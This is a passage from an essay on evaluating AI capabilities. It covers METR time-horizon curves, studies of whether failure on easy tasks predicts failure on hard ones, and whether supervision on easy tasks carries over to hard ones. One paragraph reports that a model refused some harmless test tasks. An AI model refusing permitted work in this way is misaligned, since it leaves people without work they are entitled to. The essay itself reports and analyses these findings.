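Suppose an evaluator uses the 228 tasks and reports that a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. These two numbers determine the whole curve. They make *β* equal to 1, so the chance of success on a task of *t* hours is 1/(1 + *t*/4), and each doubling of task length halves the odds of success.

| Time a person needs | Success according to the curve | Basis |
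|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | inferred, but the tests include tasks of similar length |
| 1 hour | 80% | reported horizon, read off the curve |
| 4 hours | 50% | reported horizon, read off the curve |
| 32 hours | 11% | inferred beyond the longest task |

The evaluator measured only passes and failures on particular tasks, not these percentages. Even the two horizons are points on a curve fitted to those results. Kwa notes that METR's 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because the same two parameters produce both.

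The evaluator can check the 94 percent figure against the model's results on tasks of about 15 minutes. If the model solved only 85 percent of those, the observed rate is better evidence than the curve. The evaluator can't check the 11 percent figure for 32-hour tasks this way, because none of the 228 tasks takes longer than 30 hours. That figure depends entirely on the assumption that success keeps falling at the same pace.

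A model with an 11 percent success rate on 32-hour tasks may still be able to do them. It might have a one-in-nine chance of solving any such task on each attempt, so that eight independent attempts would give it about a 61 percent chance, or it might solve one task in nine every time and never solve the others. METR's results are a mixture of the two. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a harm requires one particular 32-hour task, we can't tell from the curve whether the model can do it.

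### Disputes over the fit

Failing very easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. METR's curve comes close to 100 percent for the shortest tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the best fit is a shallower curve, which is higher at the long end. When Barry changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Still, Barry found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by at most 35 percent, generally within the published error bars. But those error bars are very wide, and an evaluator who needs an upper limit on a model's ability would have to use the top of the range.

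Human time may also not track model difficulty evenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 26 models with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for models rose with human time across most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires, though both are tenfold increases. An evaluator also has little reason to expect a 25-minute task to be harder for a model than a 3-minute one. The flexible curve still has an ordering built in, because Nguyen and Fithian never let difficulty fall as human time rises. If longer tasks were easier for models somewhere in the range, the curve could only show that as a flat stretch.

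Nguyen and Fithian's results also support METR's numbers as a measure of ability. When they estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled it, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's ranking of models may therefore be sound even where its conversion into hours is not. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the roughly linear relationship will continue for tasks longer than those tested.

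Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty, and this matters most for the 80% horizon. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length but only 0.8 minutes for a task drawn at random, against METR's figure of about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold. METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects the variation, because they fit it to all tasks of each length together, and Moss accepted having wrongly described METR's figure as one for average tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, possibly because it treated tasks with measured times separately from those with estimated ones. One reanalysis therefore gave shorter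 80% horizons than METR's and the other gave longer ones, so an 80% horizon is weak support for a claim that a model is reliable.

Critics also doubt that the tests represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's were 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI reported for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on another capability index into METR horizons. But METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and found that performance drops substantially when graders assess the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

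Each horizon also depends on a small number of tasks. Much of the progress in 2025 was at horizons of 1 to 4 hours, and *How to game the METR plot* (2025) pointed out that only 14 tasks in the original set fell in that range. The later set is larger, but when Barry left out the tasks that METR had made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks. Barry also estimated that one in five of the experts' estimates of human times is off by more than a factor of four, and suggested that correcting for such noise could reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent.

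Kwa replies that the important result was the long-run rate of growth, which is much less sensitive to such errors than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 4 hours could correspond to a true one of less than 2 hours or more than 9. A reliable growth rate is useful for planning, but the decision to release a model depends on what that model can do.

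## Do models that fail easy tasks also fail harder ones?

METR's curve shows how often a model succeeds across many tasks of a given length. An evaluator who stops testing after a failure relies on a narrower claim, that a model's failure on one easy task predicts its failure on a particular harder one. Testing this claim requires pairs of tasks in which one is indisputably harder than the other.

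In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built ConsisEval, a set of paired easy and hard questions. They took the easy questions from public tests in three domains: 298 school maths problems that need three steps, 164 short programming tasks, and 270 writing instructions with a single constraint, such as a ban on commas. GPT-4 drafted harder versions of each, and human annotators chose the best draft, checked it and corrected it. Each hard question had to require all the steps or knowledge needed for its easy partner, plus more. For example, one easy question is how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. In the harder version, each bedroom has two windows, and the question is how many windows there are.

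Yang and colleagues introduced the consistency score to summarise the results:

consistency score = Σ *P*(easyᵢ) × *P*(hardᵢ) ÷ Σ *P*(hardᵢ)

*P*(easyᵢ) and *P*(hardᵢ) are the model's chances of solving the two questions in pair *i* on a single attempt, and the sums run over all the pairs. For small models, Yang and colleagues estimated these chances from 20 attempts per question. For the largest models, they made at least three attempts per question and continued up to 20 if none had succeeded. Multiplying the chances assumes that attempts at the two questions are independent, which is reasonable because the model answers each separately.

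Suppose there are only two pairs of questions. In the first, the model always solves the easy question and solves the hard one 90 percent of the time. In the second, it solves the easy question 50 percent of the time and the hard one 10 percent of the time. The consistency score is (1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 95 percent. The second pair hardly affects the score because the model rarely solves its hard question.

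GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average of the 19 models, at 92.2 percent, with 88.1 percent in code, 91.8 in instruction following and 96.8 in maths. Llama3-70B and Claude 3 Opus were within half a point. Baichuan2-7B had the lowest average, at 51.0 percent. Yang and colleagues argue that a person who made no careless mistakes would score 100 percent, but they did not test any people.

More capable models usually had higher consistency scores. Yang and colleagues point to Claude 3 Opus as an exception, because it solved slightly more of the maths questions than GPT-4 Turbo but had a lower consistency score, though by only 0.2 points. Their code results include a clearer exception. DeepseekLLM-67B solved 57 percent of the hard questions and Qwen1.5-72B only 47 percent, yet Qwen's consistency score was 1.5 points higher.

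Yang and colleagues also looked at maths pairs in which GPT-4 was more likely to solve the hard question than the easy one. On one easy question, it reached the right answer and then kept calculating, apparently because the question included unnecessary details. On another, it correctly chose to use Tuesday's dancing time but then put Thursday's figure into the sum. It also mistook the cost of a journey for the cost of the tickets, counted days from one instead of zero, and made an arithmetic error while solving an equation. These look like slips by a model that has the necessary skills, but Yang and colleagues could not explain why they occurred on the easy questions and not on the hard ones.

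A high consistency score also depends a lot on how well the model does on easy questions in general. In code, GPT-4 Turbo solved 85.5 percent of all the easy questions and 88.1 percent of those whose harder partner it had solved, a difference of only 2.6 points. Some of the easy questions may also have been in the training data, which would raise the score further. OpenAI had reported that a quarter of the public programming test Yang and colleagues used was contaminated in this way.

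### Reversing the inference

As the first section showed, a high consistency score doesn't justify stopping after a failure on an easy task. Yang and colleagues did not report how often a model solves the hard question after failing the easy one, but their averages are enough to work it out. The share of violations is *P*(hard) × (1 − consistency score), and dividing it by the share of failures on the easy question gives

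chance of solving the hard question after failing the easy one = *P*(hard) × (1 − consistency score) ÷ (1 − *P*(easy))

In the example with two pairs, this is 0.5 × 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 10 percent. The last column below applies the formula to the published figures for two real models. Yang and colleagues did not measure these values separately.

| Model and domain | Solves the hard question | Consistency score | Solves the hard question after failing the easy one |
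|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, code | 81% | 88% | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, instruction following | 74% | 92% | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, maths | 93% | 97% | 78% |
| Llama2-7B, code | 10% | 63% | 4% |
| Llama2-7B, instruction following | 27% | 76% | 12% |
| Llama2-7B, maths | 5% | 58% | 3% |

GPT-4 Turbo's best consistency score appears alongside its worst result in the last column. In 1,000 attempts at maths pairs, it would fail the easy question about 38 times but solve the hard one in about 30 of those cases. An evaluator who skipped the hard question whenever the model failed the easy one would rarely skip any, but would usually miss a correct answer when they did. The 78 percent figure is sensitive to rounding because it is calculated from two small numbers based on figures published to one decimal place, but the true value must be between about 76 and 80 percent.

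For Llama2-7B, the same inference is right 97 percent of the time in maths, even though the model's consistency score is far lower. But the model fails 95 percent of the hard maths questions anyway, so an evaluator who predicted failure on every hard question without running any easy ones would do nearly as well. Failing the easy question is most informative for GPT-4 Turbo in instruction following, where it roughly halves the chance of success on the hard one. Even there, an evaluator who inferred failure on the hard question would be wrong about four times in ten.

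So inferring that a model would fail harder tasks because it failed easy ones was most accurate for a model too weak for the answer to matter much, and least accurate for the strongest model in the study. The evaluators who most need to rule out dangerous abilities are testing strong models.

### What one failed attempt shows

A model that fails a task once may be unable to do it, or it may usually succeed and have failed this time. Suppose that out of 100 easy tasks, a model can never solve ten and has a 90% chance of solving each of the others. If the evaluator runs each task once, the model will fail the ten it can't do and about nine that it usually solves, so chance will account for almost half of its roughly 19 failures.

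Repeating the failed tasks soon separates those the model can usually do from those it can't. If the model succeeds at a task 90 percent of the time, its chance of failing three times in a row is one in 1,000, so more than 99 percent of the tasks it fails three times in a row are ones it can't do. This works so well only because no task in the example has a success rate between zero and 90 percent. If the success rate could be anything, three straight failures are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate as high as 63 percent. Six failures lower that limit to 39 percent, and 20 lower it to 14 percent. As with spot checks, a limit of 1 percent takes 299 straight failures, and even then a user who can easily retry might get one success in a few hundred attempts.

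Repeated attempts also aren't fully independent, since a model can make the same mistake every time. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models on 200 questions, several times each, with the models taking a series of actions to find each answer. On the hard questions, where fewer than 40 percent of all runs succeeded, some models repeated the same sequence of actions, and in 85 percent of those cases they were wrong every time. When a model varied its actions, it found the right answer at least once in 39 percent of cases. An evaluator therefore has more reason to continue testing a model that tries something different on each run. A model that repeats the same failed approach may need different instructions or tools, because more runs will probably give the same result.

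### Easy tasks as models grew

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether models become dependable on easy tasks as they improve. They ran 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models released between 2020 and 2023 on additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text-editing tasks such as rearranging a timetable. They asked each question in 15 wordings and scored its difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the share of people expected to fail it.

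The ordering held on average. In nearly every combination of model family and subject, the share of correct answers fell clearly as questions got harder for humans. But models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60 percent correct even on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

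A model that improves mostly on hard questions will produce more violations of the assumed ordering, because it passes more hard questions while still failing easy ones. Zhou and colleagues give the example of models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but may get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong, then get it right when the user types the sum with a plus sign. They also found that some wordings worked better on hard questions than on easy ones, so part of the ordering can depend on how the evaluator phrases a task.

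People did not reliably catch these errors. Zhou and colleagues asked participants to judge the models' answers. Only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams did the models give few wrong answers and people mistake few of them for right ones. The models are now several generations old, and none used tools or the long step-by-step reasoning of later models. The study is still useful because it shows that models can fail at every level of difficulty despite a strong average trend.

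### Questions that reveal understanding in people

Besides ranking questions by difficulty, examiners save work by picking a few questions that only someone who understands the subject could answer, and assuming that anyone who answers them can handle the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls a minimal set of such questions a *keystone*. A keystone works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question exposes the mistake. A keystone designed for people is a valid test of a language model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's.

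Mancoridis and colleagues tested this with definitions, on the assumption that a person who can define a concept clearly can also use it. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 percent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40 percent of those that asked them to edit one. When asked to judge whether something was an example, they were wrong on just over a quarter of the questions, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing counts as 1.

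In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't. This is hard to explain as a consistent misunderstanding of ABAB. To test for inconsistency more generally, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write examples and non-examples of a concept and then classify their own work in a separate conversation. The models contradicted themselves about 11 percent of the time on average, but GPT-4o did so about 32 percent of the time.

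One correct definition may be too small a test of understanding, so Mancoridis and colleagues simulated larger tests that also required several correct classifications. These predicted a model's other answers only modestly better. No people attempted the same tasks under the same conditions, so we don't know how often someone who gave a correct definition would also have failed. However, the failures printed in the paper do look like mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make.

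### Adding one step at a time

Ranking tasks is easiest when each one repeats the previous one and adds a step. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, wrote 40 questions, ten each in maths, science, language and code, and made 30 versions of each. Version one might ask for the result of applying a rule to a grid of numbers once, and version 30 for the result after 30 times. They checked by hand for shortcuts, such as results that repeat in a cycle, and ran 11 reasoning models eight times on every version.

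The ordering held well when Zhang and colleagues averaged the logarithm of each model's accuracy over all 40 questions at each number of steps. Across the 11 models, the correlation between this average and the number of steps ranged from −0.87 to −0.98, where −1 would mean that the average fell with every added step.

The pattern was often weaker within single subjects. The correlation was only −0.32 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in language and −0.40 for Qwen3-80B in maths, though both models had correlations below −0.9 across all subjects together. The weaker correlations may not reflect serious violations of the order, because if a model gets nearly every version right, its accuracy hardly changes with the number of steps, and random variation can disturb the order. The strong overall correlations also do not show that single questions follow the order, because averaging 320 answers at each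 step hides most exceptions.

Zhang and colleagues open with one such exception. DeepSeek-R1 solved a squaring question 38 percent of the time and a longer question, which required it to work out a sum and then square it, 50 percent of the time. If they ran each question eight times, as in their main tests, the gap is the difference between three correct answers and four, which chance could easily produce.

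An evaluator also can't calculate the success rate on a long task from the rates on its parts. If a model solves one question 80 percent of the time and an unrelated one 70 percent of the time, multiplying the rates suggests that we would expect it to solve both 56 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues joined 250 pairs of unrelated maths questions and found that success rates on the pairs differed greatly from those calculated this way in all 11 models.

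Failing one part of a task doesn't determine whether a model fails the whole task either. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, split ten complex tasks involving images or video into 46 smaller ones and tested 12 leading models on them. The part a model did worst on was rarely the part that most limited its success on the whole task. In one task with six parts, the models did worst on part five, but supplying the right answer to part two alone raised success on the whole task from 27 to 65 percent. For 10 of the 12 models, even wrong answers to the parts improved results on tasks that required higher-level reasoning, compared with no answers. Hu and colleagues therefore allowed for the possibility that doing better on a part could make a model do worse on the whole task.

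### Easy tasks in late 2026

Newer models make far fewer mistakes on easy tasks, so testers have to search for them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) began with simple tasks such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture or giving the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. People had to be able to do each task without special knowledge, and at least one of five leading models had to fail it at least once in four attempts. The Google team then wrote variants of each task by making changes such as different names, a new order of clauses or a new picture layout. They kept a task only if at least three of four people had solved the original version without tools. The final test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, and 58 percent include an image.

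Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every prompt. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. To pass a family, a model had to answer each of its four prompts correctly four times out of four. By this measure, the same five models averaged 86 percent, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92 percent. All five gave at least one correct answer in every family, so the failures rarely meant that a model lacked the skill entirely.

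If failures were random, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61 percent of the time. The real figure is higher because failures cluster on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra consistently failed about 2 percent of the prompts and was almost always right on the rest, so further attempts would have changed little. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and half from prompts it failed only some of the time.

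About 73 percent of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often miscounts or mistakes about position, direction or path. More time to reason helped much less with visual tasks than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, the share of families it passed rose by 42 percentage points in maths and similar tasks, but by only 3 points in vision.

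How hard people found a task was a poor guide to whether models would fail it. Across all the tasks the team wrote, people scored lowest on maths and symbol manipulation (76 percent) and highest on vision (84 percent). The 18 models showed the opposite pattern on the tasks in the final test, scoring 98 percent on maths and 83 percent on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The team picked tasks that models had failed, so these figures don't describe everyday questions. Some human errors were also probably slips that a calculator would have prevented. But even in the final test, models did no better on tasks that all four people had solved than on those that one person had failed.

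Kelly and colleagues also tested the assumption that a model will either pass or fail all tasks of the same kind. When a model failed one prompt in a family, it was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5 percent of families, compared with the 77.4 percent expected if each prompt's result were independent of the rest. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had one prompt with failures and three that the model solved every time. Since a failure is such weak evidence about a nearly identical prompt, an evaluator can hardly use it to settle the result of a much harder task.

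Meanwhile, AI systems were solving problems that no person had solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open mathematical problems that it had given to a model. About 63 percent of the results were full solutions, and 42 percent came with a complete proof that a computer could check. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

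These successes can't be paired directly with the failures in *Humanity's First Exam*, because Alpöge used internal models and Kelly and colleagues tested public ones. Research mathematics and counting mugs also need different skills, so an evaluator who treats difficulty as a partial order would not have ranked one above the other. But an evaluator who ranks all tasks in a single list, from tasks that any adult can do to tasks that experts can't, would have to put the mugs near the bottom and the Riemann hypothesis at the top. If that evaluator had worked up the list and stopped at the first failure, they would have missed most of what current models can do.

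Success among the hardest problems was uneven too. OpenAI's model produced results on only about 9 percent of the problems it was given, but its proofs covered 90 (18 percent) of the 500 open problems that an AI-generated ranking lists as the most important. Importance is only loosely related to difficulty, but the model's successes were clearly not limited to minor problems.

### Which violations are real?

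When a model fails an easy task but solves a harder one, the evaluator has to decide whether the ordering is wrong or something else explains the result.

Chance is the simplest alternative explanation when a model fails an easy task and solves a hard one. Even if the model's success rate is at least as high on the easy task, the probability of this result with one attempt at each can be as high as one in four, a maximum reached when both rates are 50 percent. With *k* attempts at each, the probability that every easy attempt fails and every hard one succeeds is at most (¼)^*k*.

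| Attempts at each task | Highest chance of a complete reversal if the rates are in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 |
| 6 | 1 in 4,096 |

Even if a model's success rates were perfectly ordered, one attempt at each question in ConsisEval's 732 pairs could produce up to 183 violations on average. With six attempts at each question, there would be fewer than one pair on average in which the model failed the easier question every time and solved the harder one every time. Chance also can't explain why different models fail the same prompt. In one family of spatial puzzles in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That prompt produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three produced 11 in total. A manual check had found all four prompts clear and consistent.

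Flawed questions are harder to deal with because repeating them gives the same false result. They also make up a larger share of failures as models improve. If 1 percent of the easy questions have a wrong answer in the marking scheme, and a model answers those correctly but fails 2 percent of the others, about a third of its apparent failures are the testers' errors. Kelly and colleagues looked for tasks that models fail. They audited the 251 families that had passed the human test and removed 115 because of ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers, unfaithful variants or grading problems. In a later check, another AI model judged that only 3 percent of the remaining wrong answers might be defensible.

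Hard questions can be flawed as well. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30 percent of the chemistry and biology answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert knowledge, were likely wrong. A model that knew the right answers to those questions would score low on them, and an evaluator might conclude that it had reached the limit of its ability.

Some failures are refusals rather than wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6 percent of its attempts at *Humanity's First Exam*, which lowered the share of families it passed from 67 to 63 percent. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, since a model should not refuse harmless tasks. That makes sense for a test of reliability, but an evaluator measuring capability should leave refusals out, because a model that declines an easy task may still be able to do a harder one.

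The ranking itself may also be wrong. In one of ConsisEval's sample pairs, George has 200 bananas and 45 percent more pears than bananas. The easy question asks how many fruits he has, and the hard one adds oranges, apples and prices and asks what all the fruit is worth. Working out the value doesn't require the total number of pears and bananas, so the hard question uses all the skills the easy one does, but not all the same steps. A model that solved only the hard question would therefore violate the assumed ordering without contradicting itself.

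Evaluators could instead rank tasks by how hard models find them, as the Rasch model does, but that ranking depends on which models supply the results. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) treats this as an open question for its own data and compares the rankings from two separate groups of four models. To justify skipping a test, the evaluator also has to fix the ranking before seeing the new model's results. Once we know that models misjudge positions in pictures, we can fairly call such tasks hard for models, and a model that proves the Riemann hypothesis but fails one of them no longer violates the ranking. But if the evaluator moves a task up the list whenever a model fails it, no result can count as a violation, and the list can't predict the outcome of a task that nobody has run.

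## Does supervision on easy tasks carry over to hard ones?

The evaluators in the previous section inferred failure on hard tasks from failure on easy ones. Developers who train models often rely on success carrying over instead. Suppose they can grade a model's work on tasks one to five but not on the harder tasks six to ten. They reward good answers on the first five and expect the model to do as well on the rest. Researchers call this carry-over *easy-to-hard generalisation*.

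A ranking by difficulty doesn't support this inference, because a model that passes task five may still fail task six. The developers must also assume that training which improves a model's answers on easy tasks also improves its answers on hard ones. If that is true, they don't need to grade the tasks that only experts could grade, or the ones that nobody could.

### Favourable results from 2024

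Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this premise on four public sets of questions, covering school science, high-school and college science and maths, general knowledge, and maths word problems. They sorted the questions by several measures of human difficulty, such as school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They then showed their main model, Llama-2-70B, eight or ten solved examples, either all easy or all hard, and tested it only on hard questions. In other versions of the experiment, they used 160 examples to train the model or a small classifier on top of it. They summarised the results as a ratio:

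supervision gap recovered = (*E* − *U*) ÷ (*H* − *U*)

*E* is the model's accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, *H* is its accuracy after hard examples, and *U* is its accuracy with no examples. If a model scores 50 percent with no examples, 58 percent with easy ones and 60 percent with hard ones, the easy examples recover 80 percent of the gap between *U* and *H*.

On all six human measures of difficulty, Llama-2-70B recovered between 70 and 100 percent of the gap. Some of these estimates are very imprecise. The figure for general knowledge was 72 percent, give or take 93 points, which is compatible with no benefit. The figure for school science sorted by grade was more precise, at 96 percent, give or take 10 points.

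The gap was often small. Examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy from 86 to 92 percent on the full school science test, and from 48 to 57 percent on high-school and college science and maths. The model could evidently already answer many of these questions. Hase and colleagues think the easy examples drew out knowledge the model had picked up in its original training, and they do not conclude that it learned new skills.

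The benefit also fell as the examples became easier. On college questions, high-school examples recovered 97 percent of the gap, eighth-grade examples 74 percent and third-grade examples 57 percent. Even so, when Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard example costs twice as much to label as an easy one, spending the same budget on easy examples usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. Easy examples also did better than hard ones on college questions when 10 percent of the easy labels and 20 percent of the hard labels were wrong.

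In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a *reward model*, a model that learns to score answers, on easy problems and used it to grade solutions to hard ones step by step. The method relies on the principle that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. They used competition maths problems with five official levels of difficulty, trained the reward model on solutions to problems at levels one to three, and tested the method on 500 problems from all five levels.

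They first used the reward model to choose among solutions. A model with 34 billion parameters generated 1,024 solutions to each problem, and each solution counted as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the reward model's score. This method answered 52.5 percent of the problems correctly, while a simple majority vote over 256 solutions answered at most 46 percent correctly. The advantage over simple voting was larger on the harder problems. In programming, using a reward model trained on introductory problems to choose among 16 solutions raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3 to 10.7 percent.

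Sun and colleagues then used the reward model to train a smaller model by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 28.8 to 34.0 percent, slightly above the 33.0 percent of the best earlier model, which had been trained on all five levels. But almost all of the improvement came on easy problems. The published percentages imply that the model solved 23 more of the 238 easy problems and only three more of the 262 hard ones. With another training set, it solved 41 more easy problems and seven more hard ones. So the reward model was much more useful for picking out good solutions to hard problems than for teaching a model to write them.

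### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran a more detailed test in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They used six sets of questions: school science, maths word problems, competition maths, expert-level multiple-choice questions, varied reasoning puzzles, and long stories such as murder mysteries. They estimated each question's difficulty by fitting the Rasch model to published results from between 4,354 and 5,870 language models per set, rather than by asking people. They then divided each set into ten equal groups, from the easiest for models to the hardest.

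The resulting order was very stable. Fitting the formula to a random quarter of the models produced almost the same ranking, and two newer models not used in the ranking also did worse as the groups got harder.

Kordi and colleagues started with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. For each model, they trained a separate copy on each of the ten groups and compared that copy's accuracy on the other nine groups with the original model's.

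Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and with large gaps some models did worse than with no extra training. When Qwen2.5-14B trained on the easiest tenth of the expert-level questions, for example, it did well on neighbouring groups, but its results worsened quickly in the harder half. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. On the reasoning puzzles, models that trained on the hardest group got worse at the easiest.

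The size of the effect varied by subject. Training on school science changed almost nothing at any level. On maths word problems, a moderate benefit carried over to other levels in the Qwen models, but mostly not in the Llama models. Larger models scored higher overall but showed the same narrow pattern of improvement.

The design has some limits. It trains on a single band of difficulty, which developers rarely do, and some of the groups were small, with about 76 questions each for the stories and 117 for school science. The competition maths problems all came from the highest of the five official levels, so Sun and colleagues would have counted even the "easy" group as hard.

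### How well human difficulty matches model difficulty

Kordi and colleagues also compared their ranking with measures of human difficulty. Most of the correlations were weak, between −0.3 and 0.3. The table includes the strongest ones and two in the opposite direction.

| Questions | Measure of human difficulty | Correlation with model difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | length of the answer | 0.56 |
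| Maths word problems | number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| Reasoning puzzles | length of the question | 0.42 |
| Competition maths | number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| Expert-level multiple choice | length of the answer | −0.28 |

School level and experts' ratings were hardly related to model difficulty. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. This question was in the hardest tenth of the school science questions, and both Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river was in the easiest tenth.

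These correlations are low partly because the questions within each set span a narrow range. The school science questions run only from third to eighth grade, and within that range other features of a question can easily matter more than its grade. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours, the longer ones are mostly harder for models too. Hase and colleagues likewise found that average accuracy fell as human difficulty rose. Human difficulty can therefore predict a model's average accuracy over a wide range and still be a poor guide to which of two school questions the model will fail.

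### Why the studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies overestimated easy-to-hard generalisation because they mostly relied on how hard questions are for humans. If school grade is almost unrelated to how hard a question is for models, a set of third-grade questions contains many that models find hard. A model trained on that set practises at nearly every level of model difficulty, so it doesn't have to generalise from easy to hard in the way Kordi and colleagues tested.

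This explanation is partly good news for overseers. They choose training tasks that people can grade, so human difficulty is the measure that matters to them in practice. Those tasks may happen to cover a wide range of difficulty for the model, but nobody can confirm that the tasks people can't grade fall within that range.

But the choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement. Hase and colleagues also tried a measure based on how poorly smaller models predicted the right answers, and easy examples still worked well. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) ranked tasks by one model's own success rate. Training on the easier half raised that model's score on the harder half of a simulated shopping test by 60.1 points, although training on hard tasks often helped more.

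The studies also measure success differently. Suppose a model scores 60 percent on hard questions before training, and 61 percent after training on either easy or hard ones. Easy training recovered 100 percent of the gain from hard training by the ratio Hase and colleagues used, and raised the score by one point by the measure Kordi and colleagues used. An overseer needs to know both results, because easy data can work as well as hard data even when neither improves the model much.

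Their starting points differed too. Llama-2-70B had not been trained to follow instructions, so a few examples could greatly change how it used its existing knowledge. The models that Kordi and colleagues trained could already answer such questions, so extra training had less knowledge to draw out and more opportunity to do damage.

The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues used *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares several methods on planning problems. Models trained only on the simpler problems improved on the harder ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning worked best.

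Reinforcement learning on easy tasks doesn't always help, though. In *Chart-RL* (2026), training on easy chart-reading tasks lowered models' scores on two tests by about 1 percent, while training on hard tasks raised them by 17 and 12 percent. By contrast, *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that in maths, reinforcement learning that began with a small set of easy labelled problems beat both supervised and unsupervised alternatives. Yang and colleagues, who built the paired questions in the previous section, found that hard training data improved consistency more than easy data did.

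No study has varied the difficulty measure, the starting model and the training method one at a time, so we can't say how much of the disagreement each explains. Training on a mixture of difficulties seems safest, but an overseer who can grade only easy tasks can't do that. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that models trained on very easy or very hard maths problems generally did worse than models trained on a varied set.

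### Hard to do and hard to check

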